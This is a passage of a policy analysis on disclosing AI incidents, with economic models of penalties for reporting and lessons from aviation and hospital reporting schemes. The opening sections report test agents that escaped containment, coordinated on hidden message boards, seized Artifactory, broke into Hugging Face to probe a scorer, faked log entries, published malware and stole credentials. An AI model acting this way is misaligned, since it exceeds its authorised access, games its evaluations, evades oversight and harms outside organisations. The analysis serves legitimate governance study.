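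OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contained the facts most damaging to the company. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused Artifactory to break down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face.

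None of this was in the announcement of 21 July. OpenAI may not have pieced it together by then, but some of its employees had known parts of it for weeks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day in August, explains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Security staff had identified the message board eight days before that response began, but the information had not reached those leaders. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why, and its answer might be more useful to other developers than the list of flaws that the agents exploited.

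The events of late June would already count as a control incident under the US guidance of October 2026, because agents had compromised their operator's controls without being told to. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the software meant to supply them with packages. It told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory the next day, which allowed JFrog to begin a repair. OpenAI did not disclose the incident itself at that point, so other developers had no reason to check their own systems.

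Telling JFrog followed the routine of coordinated disclosure, but no comparable routine existed for telling other developers about the agents.

An earlier warning might also have helped Hugging Face. In May, agents in training found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left in public view, and used some of them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, and its report gives no date on which it told Hugging Face. But the agents began the July attack with 14 more exposed tokens, which they found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A warning in May might have led Hugging Face to search for such tokens before the agents did.

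OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is the only source for this claim.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's first announcement had not mentioned any cooperation between agents.

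Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had originally said that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI acknowledged in its August account that many agents continued the attack days after they had a correct answer.

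A developer who read only the July announcement might have responded by hiding answer keys more carefully, which would not have removed this motive. Hugging Face's staff could reconstruct what the agents did, but outsiders needed OpenAI's records to learn why they did it, because the agents' reasoning was recorded on OpenAI's servers and Hugging Face could not read it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

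OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

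OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. As a safeguard, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe it, and they wrote that it had not. This statement helps readers judge the redactions without seeing the redacted material, but it only works if the investigators are willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation they will need again.

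METR cannot fine anyone, but its investigators wrote that they were aware their work might still discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

More time and data improved the report considerably. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which were also in the first set. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

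Some doubts remained even with the larger set. Nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. It missed data, invented some differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

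The records may be imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July, agents had also gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to alter the message board, and OpenAI copied its contents the next day. The investigators think deletions were unlikely but could not rule them out. An incident reporting system that relies on developers' logs may therefore also need a way to check them.

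According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators at OpenAI had less access. They read transcripts and spoke at some length with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and training was outside their scope. OpenAI suspects that training had rewarded the model for related kinds of cheating. Outsiders have not been able to test this, so the most important question for other developers, whether their own training produces the same behaviour, remains open.

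### Who learned from it

Security teams learned about the attack mainly from Hugging Face, which published a technical timeline on 27 July. Elastic, a company that sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to a rule that could detect it. Elastic had an obvious interest in concluding that its products already monitored for this behaviour, but defenders without those products could use the same list of stages to check what their own alarms would have caught. Also on 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an association of security professionals, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an incident report for security chiefs whose organisations run AI agents. Hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it.

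Hugging Face's complaint about commercial models may also have had an effect. By 21 July, five days after the complaint, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders fuller use of its models for security work. The programme addresses the problem Hugging Face had described, though OpenAI did not say the complaint was the reason.

Other developers depended on OpenAI for information about what caused the attack, because the conditions that produced it were at OpenAI. They could learn in July that agents had escaped from a closed test environment, but they had to wait until August for the full account of the warning signs, the message board and the tasks that triggered the agents' behavior. Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI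 model had solved. Another developer could act on this quickly by removing impossible tasks from its tests or letting agents give up on them.

Reports from several organisations also reveal patterns that no single report could. An agent at AISI left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as evidence that agents other than OpenAI's also improvise message boards. A developer might dismiss such behaviour as an oddity of its own software, but this is harder once a second organisation has seen it in another company's model.

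The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its own missed warnings. Still, announcing that a model broke into another company also advertises the model's abilities, so a developer may benefit from telling the dramatic part of the story early and the embarrassing part late.

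### Did one disclosure cause the next?

Anthropic published its disclosure nine days after OpenAI, and Chan (2026) discusses both in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its look-back review in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking specifically for what OpenAI had described, a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. Within a day it had found all three break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had known that the environments were open to the internet, and nothing suggests that either was about to find out.

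OpenAI's disclosure therefore very probably led to Anthropic's discovery, and so to warnings for organisations that did not know anyone had broken in. In the most serious case, the model had obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. The warnings were a large benefit to people who had no connection to OpenAI or Hugging Face.

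It is less clear why the announcement had this effect. Anthropic learned from it what to look for, but silence also became riskier, since journalists and customers would now ask every developer whether its own agents had done the same. Admitting to a break-in is also easier when a competitor has just admitted to a worse one. Anthropic pointed out that it had found its incidents itself, that its models had used an open connection whereas OpenAI's had broken out, and that its newest model had stopped on realising that its target was real. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether the information or the public pressure mattered more. Confidential reports shared among developers might have worked as well if it was the information, but not if it was the pressure.

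AISI's case differs from this pattern because AISI would presumably have discovered the incident even if OpenAI had published nothing. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the discovery to a security alarm on 28 July, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked at what the agent was doing and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. They had stopped all the tests within an hour of the alarm.

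The agents' activity at AISI began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. One of the models under test was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just said took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It has since acknowledged that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had described agents escaping from a closed environment, so its announcement was less obviously a warning about tests that were open by design. Still, the case shows that an organisation can read about an incident elsewhere and not change its own practices.

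AISI is now auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. It presents this as part of its response to its own incident, so there is no good reason to credit OpenAI's disclosure for the audit. AISI's report mentions the two companies' announcements but does not establish whether they made AISI more willing to publish.

Developers reviewing past runs can find only what they think to search for. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. At OpenAI, the trouble began in training, with agents that were trying to fill in a spreadsheet or find a missing scientific file. OpenAI's July announcement mentioned only a cybersecurity test, so it gave other developers no reason to search their training records. A search limited to cybersecurity tests would also miss cases like the Claude model that submitted a practice form on the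 live State Department website. If OpenAI had published its August details in July, other developers could have made their reviews broader.

### What a count of incidents measures

The organisations count incidents differently. Anthropic reported three, one for each organisation its models broke into, although four of the six runs hit the same victim. AISI reported one incident, consisting of 19 actions in 10 runs. OpenAI treats the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, although about 700 agents took part and also used accounts on four other services. Counting by runs would give totals of 6, 10 and about 700, respectively. Counting each outside organisation or service separately would turn OpenAI's one incident into five.

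Rates are also hard to compare. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about one in 12. This gap is not a measure of relative carelessness, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, set them a hard challenge that its own mistakes sometimes made harder, and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic's total also includes many runs in which the model never came across a real system.

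Incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed are also unlikely to resemble the known ones. Hugging Face had a security team and AI tools monitoring its systems, and it caught the intruder within days. The organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In AISI's case, a volunteer maintainer could see that the code was malicious but could not know that a government tester's agent had written it. Incidents at small organisations without defences like Hugging Face's are probably the least likely to become known, unless the agent's developer finds them in its own records.

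For the same reason, figures for the average time between an incident and its disclosure are likely to be too low. An incident from April that is still secret in October is not counted in the average, which will rise if the incident is disclosed the following year. More look-back reviews would also raise the average in the short run, because they find old incidents. If the following year's figures show more incidents and longer delays, the reason may be that developers have begun to search for incidents, rather than that they have become more careless and secretive.

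## How penalties change the decision to report, to look and to take care

Soon after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, warned against laws that would discourage such announcements. In the worst case, he said, companies would hide vulnerabilities "for fear that reporting them would automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns" (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls. A manufacturer sometimes knows of a defect that customers and regulators can't see, so it needs a reason to disclose it and should face consequences if it does nothing.

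Laseter and Parker could both be right, because a penalty can lead a company to hide a problem or to disclose it, depending on what the company expects to happen if it stays silent. A small model shows how the company would compare disclosure with silence.

### When a developer that knows will report

Suppose a developer knows about an incident that nobody outside has traced to it. If it reports the incident, it pays a share r of the penalty S for the incident itself. It also loses A in reputation, for example because customers leave. If it stays silent, others discover the incident with probability p. The developer then pays all of S, a penalty K for concealment, and a reputational loss B. If it cares only about its expected costs, it reports when

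rS + A ≤ p(S + K + B).

With no protection r is 1, and with full immunity it is 0. In this example, S = 10, A = 4 and B = 6, in millions of dollars. These amounts are invented, but B should be larger than A because the public also resents the cover-up. The probability p is 0.3, and at first the law has no penalty for concealment, so K = 0.

The developer then loses 0.3 × (10 + 6) = 4.8 on average by staying silent and 10 + 4 = 14 by reporting, so it stays silent, as Laseter feared. Full immunity cuts the loss from reporting to 4, which is less than 4.8, so the developer reports.

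With these numbers, full immunity is only just enough to make reporting the better choice. If the law halved the penalty for those who report, the developer would still lose 9 by reporting, nearly twice what it expects to lose by staying silent. It reports only if it expects to pay at most 8% of the penalty. Doubt about whether the authority will keep its promise has the same effect as a smaller discount. If the developer sees a 10% chance of the authority going back on full immunity, it expects to lose 1 in penalties and 4 in reputation, which is still more than it expects to lose by staying silent. An official's assurance that he will "take cooperation into account" therefore gives a company in this position little reason to report.

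The same goes for the shutdowns that Laseter mentioned. If every report led to a suspension that cost the developer another 5, reporting would still cost 9 even with immunity from fines. But some systems are too dangerous to keep running, and the authority must be able to stop them no matter who reveals the danger. It can limit how much suspensions discourage reporting by basing them on the danger alone, so that a developer gains no extra running time by keeping quiet.

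Lawmakers could instead leave the penalty for the incident in place and punish concealment. The concealment penalty, K, must then be about 31, or roughly three times the penalty for the incident itself, for 0.3 × (16 + K) to reach 14. If reporting also halves the penalty for the incident, a K of 14 is enough.

The results depend heavily on p. When p is above 87.5%, the developer reports even without protection or a penalty for concealment. A developer whose victim has already found one of its server names in the records, as Hugging Face had found OpenAI's, may be close to this point and hardly need immunity. When p is below 25%, even full immunity doesn't lead the developer to report, because the reputational loss from reporting is greater than the expected loss from silence. Parker's invisible defects fall in this range. If p is 5%, the expected loss from silence is only 0.8, and the penalty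 K would have to be 64 with full immunity, or 264 without it, to make the developer report.

Anthropic's conduct in July 2026 does not fit this part of the model well. The victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so p, the chance of discovery, was probably low, yet it published anyway. Its managers may have cared about the victims, expected customers to reward candour, or thought that OpenAI's announcement had raised p. We can't tell from one case which of these explanations is right.

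*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a similar choice for ordinary computer break-ins. Firms must report breaches to a government body, which audits some firms and fines those that did not report. Reporting costs a firm D in paperwork and lost reputation. A firm caught by an audit pays D plus the fine F, so firms report only if the chance of an audit is at least D/(D + F). Without audits, firms would not report however large the fine was.

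If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme noted that Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed over 40,000 audits. Auditing half the developers of advanced AI models is much more realistic because there are so few of them. However, a single audit could be as large as Anthropic's review of its own test runs.

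In Laube and Böhme's model, compulsory reporting, even with audits, benefits society only when disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most of their breaches, a breach at one firm endangers others, and the authority turns reports into advice that other firms can use. They knew of no evidence that authorities were good at producing such advice. The same doubt applies to any office that collects AI incident reports, and making developers report achieves little if nobody analyses the reports.

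### When it pays not to know

In these calculations, the developer already knows about the incident, but in practice it often has to search for it. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's agents was in the company's records for about three months before anyone looked.

Suppose K is 31, there is no immunity, and the penalty for concealment applies only to incidents that the developer knew about. A developer that searches its records and finds an incident expects to lose 14 if it reports the incident and 14.1 if it stays silent. A developer that never searches expects to lose only 0.3 × (10 + 6) = 4.8, from the chance that somebody else discovers the incident. Finding the incident therefore makes the developer 9.2 worse off, so the penalty discourages developers from searching for incidents even though it encourages them to report the ones they know about.

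A smaller penalty for concealment may discourage developers from looking for incidents without making them report the ones they find. When the penalty K is 10, a developer that knows of an incident loses 7.8 by staying silent, which is too little to make it report. But it now loses 3 more than it would if it didn't know.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, described this problem for crimes and other deliberate wrongs by employees. Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it has been. Monitoring and investigating benefit the company when they prevent wrongdoing, but hurt it when they expose wrongdoing they failed to prevent. Arlen and Kraakman called these losses "perverse effects" and argued that they can lead a company to avoid monitoring entirely.

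AI developers face the same trade-off. Finding one incident may let the developer correct a faulty test environment and prevent a similar one. If the second incident would also have gone unnoticed inside the company, avoiding it saves 4.8. The developer loses 9.2 by discovering the first, so the search is worthwhile only if it prevents at least two such incidents. Monitoring employees works partly because they fear losing their jobs, but a developer can't count on its agents having a similar fear, so it gains from a search only if it then repairs something.

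If we ignore this gain from repairs, a penalty for concealment can't persuade a developer to go through old records. Not knowing costs the developer 4.8 whatever K is, so it has a financial reason to search only if reporting costs 4.8 or less, and in that case it would report even if K were zero. The penalty is therefore useful mainly for incidents that a developer can't avoid learning about, because an alarm goes off or a victim phones.

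One way to encourage developers to search for incidents is to make reporting cheaper. With full immunity, reporting costs 4 and ignorance still costs 4.8, so each incident the developer finds saves it only 0.8. If a review has a 10% chance of finding an incident, the developer will spend at most 0.08, or $80,000, on it. If the authority also removed the reputational loss by keeping the report confidential, the same review would be worth $480,000.

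Another way is to punish undiscovered incidents as harshly as hidden ones, which would raise the cost of ignorance to 14.1. Laube and Böhme point out that this may happen whether or not lawmakers want it, because an audit that finds an unreported breach can't show whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, finds that when fines also cover breaches firms failed to detect, higher fines make firms spend more on detection but no more on prevention. The firms spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for all of them together.

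The risk of too much detection seems minor when the record of a break-in can go unread for months. A better objection to penalizing developers for incidents they miss is that it is unfair, because a developer that searched thoroughly would face the same penalty as one that never looked.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to give companies explicit duties to monitor, investigate and report, with a heavier penalty for those that neglect them. The penalty then depends on whether the company searched, which an authority can check even if there has been no incident. If a developer sees a 10% chance that its records contain an incident, searching under the rule with K at 31 adds 0.92 to its expected costs, plus the cost of the search. If a yearly inspection would certainly reveal a failure to search, a fine slightly above this total is enough to make searching worthwhile. Checking routine work can therefore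 succeed with much smaller penalties than waiting for somebody to discover a hidden incident.

A duty to investigate also helps a company follow through on its own plans. The company may sincerely intend to investigate any incident, but after one happens, its managers may prefer not to know what an investigation would find. If failing to investigate is itself an offence, they have a reason to do it anyway.

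A duty to search requires a duty to keep records. A penalty for hiding known incidents also requires proof that the developer knew, and the developer largely controls that proof. If the developer expects the authority to prove knowledge only half the time, a K of 31 deters only as much as a certain penalty of 15.5, and silence costs about 9.5. K would have to rise to about 61 to make reporting worthwhile again. Managers can lower the odds of proof further by discussing incidents only in person. The penalty for missing logs should therefore apply even if nobody can show that the logs would have revealed an incident. The outside investigators at OpenAI could work out why its agents attacked Hugging Face only because the company still had more than a thousand transcripts.

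Duties have a weakness too, because a developer can comply with them half-heartedly. After OpenAI's July announcement, a developer could have searched only its cybersecurity tests, found nothing and truthfully declared that it had looked. An inspector would have to know enough about AI training to ask why the search stopped there. Still, judging whether a search was reasonable is easier than discovering what a company decided not to look for.

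### What protection does to care

A developer also decides how much to spend on preventing incidents, and it will normally spend more if an incident would cost it more. Suppose it has a 20% chance of an incident each year, and a better barrier around its test environment would halve that chance for $450,000 a year. If an incident costs the developer $4.8 million, the barrier saves it $480,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If full immunity reduces the cost of an incident to $4 million, the barrier saves only $400,000 a year, and the developer doesn't buy it.

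Immunity weakens deterrence only moderately in this example, because most of the deterrence comes from the damage to the developer's reputation. If the authority also keeps the report confidential, an incident costs the developer nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the barrier at any price. The protections that most encourage reporting therefore also most weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

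*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to encourage reports without weakening deterrence. Someone who stays silent faces a penalty S with probability p, so their expected penalty is pS. If the authority charges those who report exactly this amount, which in our example is 0.3 × 10 = 3, they are no worse off than if they had stayed silent, so they report. The expected penalty for causing harm is unchanged, so people take as much care as before. The paper is mostly about people who choose to do something harmful, but it shows that the result also holds for accidents, as when a factory takes precautions against a leak and reports one if it happens.

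Their scheme lets the authority do fewer audits. If 20 of 100 companies have had an incident, an authority that audits 30% of the companies carries out 30 audits, catches 6 of the 20 on average and collects 10 from each, or 60 in total. Under the scheme, all 20 report and pay 3 each, which also comes to 60. The authority then audits 30% of the remaining 80, or 24 companies. It has to keep auditing because companies would otherwise face no penalty for staying silent. Companies that report also know what they will pay, and one that dislikes risk would pay slightly more than 3 for that certainty.

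The model leaves out reputational losses, and including them changes the result. If the report becomes public, the developer pays the charge of 3 and also loses 4 in reputation. This total of 7 is more than the 4.8 it expects to lose by staying silent, so it keeps quiet even if the discount on the fine is perfectly calculated. The loss from reporting is certain, whereas the larger loss from being found out has only a 30% chance of happening.

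Confidentiality solves this problem. If nobody outside the authority learns of the report, the developer loses 3 by reporting, so it reports. The table compares the main possibilities, and only the second row includes a penalty for concealment.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | What a developer that knows will do | What an incident costs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14 | 4.8 | Stay silent | 4.8 |
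| No protection, concealment penalty of 31 | 14 | 14.1 | Report | 14, or 4.8 if it never looks |
| Full immunity, public report | 4 | 4.8 | Report | 4 |
| Full immunity, confidential report | 0 | 4.8 | Report | 0 |
| Charge of 3, public report | 7 | 4.8 | Stay silent | 4.8 |
| Charge of 3, confidential report | 3 | 4.8 | Report | 3 |

The confidential charge of 3 does not fully restore deterrence. The developer's expected loss from an incident used to be 4.8, including 1.8 from the risk to its reputation, which confidentiality removes. The authority could make up the difference by raising the charge to 4.8, but then the developer would report only if it trusted the confidentiality completely. At a charge of 3, a developer that would lose 4 in reputation if exposed still reports as long as the chance of exposure is below 45%. This leeway matters because the developer also has to notify the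 victims, who may tell others.

The correct charge also depends on the incident. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large discount for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one if they already have a lot. If the authority set a single charge based on an average p, it would hear mainly about incidents that were likely to come out anyway. A developer that knows of an incident with only a 10% chance of discovery expects silence to cost 1.6, so it won't pay 3 to report, even in confidence. The authority can't observe p directly, but it can see whether a victim or journalist had already noticed the incident when the report arrived, and can give a larger discount if nobody had.

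There is a good argument for penalizing those who report even less than Kaplow and Shavell's formula would. In their model, a report is useful mostly because the authority saves on audits and the person reporting avoids a gamble on being caught. They mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage. With AI incidents, the information may be worth far more than the saved audits. OpenAI's announcement, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. If an ordinary report were even a fraction as useful to others, getting it could be worth losing some deterrence.

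Arlen and Kraakman make the main argument against reducing the charge to zero. They want even a company that has fulfilled all its duties to pay a residual penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an incident causes 6 units of harm and the authority learns of 60% of such incidents, the penalty is 10 units, and the company pays an average of 6 units per incident.

They give two reasons that carry over well to AI. First, regulators can't list every useful precaution, and the company knows its own systems better than they do, so it is simpler to charge the company for the harm and let it choose how to avoid it. Second, a company that doesn't have to pay for harm as long as it was careful will do too much of a risky activity. A developer might follow every rule for testing dangerous agents and still run ten times as many tests as it would if it had to pay for the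 occasional accident.

However, a residual penalty of 10 raises the cost of a public report back to 14, so Arlen and Kraakman's scheme needs heavy penalties for companies that fail to monitor or report. Kaplow and Shavell rely on the discount instead. The discount seems more dependable for incidents that only the developer's own search could reveal, because penalties that depend on outsiders discovering the incident will rarely apply. If victims are likely to notice an incident, the authority can charge much more for a reported one and companies will still report it.

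### What the model leaves out

Harm to victims enters the developer's calculation only where the law makes the developer pay for it. If an agent has moved eleven appointments at a clinic, each day of silence makes the mistake harder to undo, but the developer's cost of silence is 4.8 whether it waits a day or a year. A rule could produce many reports and still fail the clinic if the developer reports after the patients have missed their appointments. The duty to notify victims therefore needs its own deadline, and protection for reporting should not excuse a developer that misses it.

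The penalty S also combines fines paid to the state with compensation paid to victims, so waiving all of it would take money from the people who were harmed. Suppose 6 of the 10 is a fine and 4 is compensation. If the law waives only the fine, a public report costs 8 and the developer stays silent. A confidential report costs 4, and the developer makes it as long as the chance that it leaks is no more than 20%. The law can therefore protect developers without taking anything from victims, but developers will then report only if the chance of a leak is lower.

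In the model, a developer is one person who knows things and makes decisions. At OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know what security staff had already found. A penalty on the company can't change a decision that its leaders lacked the information to make. It may also discourage the people who have the information from telling the leaders, if they expect to be blamed for the fine. Arlen and Kraakman assume that a company acts to maximise its profits, and accept that penalties on individual managers may be necessary when it doesn't.

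Employees can also raise p by leaking. Suppose 20 people know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is about 33%. Combined with the 30% chance of discovery from outside, this raises p to about 53% and the cost of silence to 8.5. If the authority left the charge at 3, a public report would cost 7, so the developer would report even in public. But under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the charge would rise with p to about 5.3, and a public report would cost 9.3, again more than silence.

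However, employees can leak only what somebody has found. A developer that never searches its records still faces a cost of 4.8, compared with at least 7 for one that searches and then reports publicly. Protecting employees who speak out therefore makes developers more likely to report what they know, but also gives them a reason to search less or to let fewer people read the logs. This makes a legal duty to search more important when employees are free to talk.

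## What aviation, medicine and data breaches show about protected reporting

The developer's costs in the model were invented, but several industries have offered the same bargain in practice, reducing the penalty for people or companies that admit a mistake. Very few of these schemes can measure how much harm they prevent, though nearly all count the reports they receive. Reports may rise because people have become more candid, because more is going wrong, or because the industry has grown.

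| Field | What the rules offer or demand | What people have measured | Reports or safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The regulator can't use the report, and waives penalties for some unintended violations | Reports received and alerts sent | Reports |
| Danish hospitals | Staff must report, and nobody may discipline them for doing so | Reports; one review also looked for safer care | Mostly reports |
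| US hospitals | Courts can't normally obtain a hospital's safety analyses | How many hospitals take part and what they think of it | Neither |
| US data breaches | Companies must notify the people affected | Identity theft | Safety |
| US pollution | Companies that find and report their own violations pay smaller fines | Disclosures, later compliance and environmental performance | Both |

### How pilots report to NASA

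On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

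The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, was badly placed to run a protected reporting system. Since 1968 it had offered immunity to anyone who reported a near collision in the air, as described in its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). But according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), participants in the FAA's study of near collisions came to believe that it had manipulated or left out their data. When the FAA started a general reporting programme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it and few reports arrived. The FAA then asked the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

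Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies at the wrong altitude. She reports it to NASA on a form with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it reveals an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends an alert without her name to whoever can correct it. An analyst may phone her for more details. NASA then returns the time-stamped strip to her as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes anything else that could identify her. The most useful accounts go into a public database, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that the originals are destroyed. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

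The pilot gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. One is a use ban. The FAA promises not to seek her report from NASA or use it in any enforcement action. The other is a safe harbour, for when the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, perhaps from a controller. It may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

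- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the name still attached. It has kept the names on all other reports secret, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

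Until 1979, the safe harbour was much wider, and a single report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver and keep only confidentiality. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

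Bond's critics admitted that some pilots abused the waiver, but they disputed his figures. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. That leaves fewer than 40 cases in two years that were clearly attributable to the waiver.

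The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only the person who files the report, who must prove they filed it, and the FAA can still investigate. Aviation groups had warned that pilots would stop reporting if they lost their immunity, but the number of reports NASA received rose from just over 5,000 a year before the change to 106,087 in 2023. Growth in air travel and the convenience of filing online probably explain much of the increase, but the system did not need blanket immunity to keep receiving reports.

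The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying has become. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA took the surge in 2023, which it put at 52% above the 2020 level, as a good sign. But the 2023 total was still slightly below that of 2019. Reports had dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, so the drop is not evidence that pilots had become less willing to report.

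The alerts are better evidence. NASA has sent more than 8,150 of them, or about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to repaint and enlarge the marking on a closed piece of pavement so that pilots would not mistake it for a taxiway. NASA can't order such repairs, and Bond argued in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified. The individual repairs are real, but NASA calls the number of accidents they prevented "unknowable".

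The railways copied aviation's reporting system with much less success. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting in nine US industries and found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined the confidential system that NASA runs for rail. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent recipient and a promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

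### Hospitals: many reports, little evidence of safer care

In 2001, Danish researchers examined the records of 1,097 hospital patients and found that 9% had suffered an adverse event, meaning harm connected with their treatment. They judged 40% of these events preventable. Parliament responded in 2003 with a law, in force from January 2004, that requires hospital staff to report adverse events and near misses.

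According to the Health Foundation, the law protects people who report from discipline by their employer, action by the National Board of Health and criminal sanctions by the courts "as a result of such reporting". It bans the use of a report against the person who made it, but doesn't provide the safe harbour that pilots have. The authorities that handle complaints and discipline can't see the reports, but a doctor can still face discipline if a patient complains about the same event. Hospitals and regional authorities analyse the reports and send them without names to the National Board of Health, which is supposed to spread the lessons. Staff may report anonymously, but most give their names.

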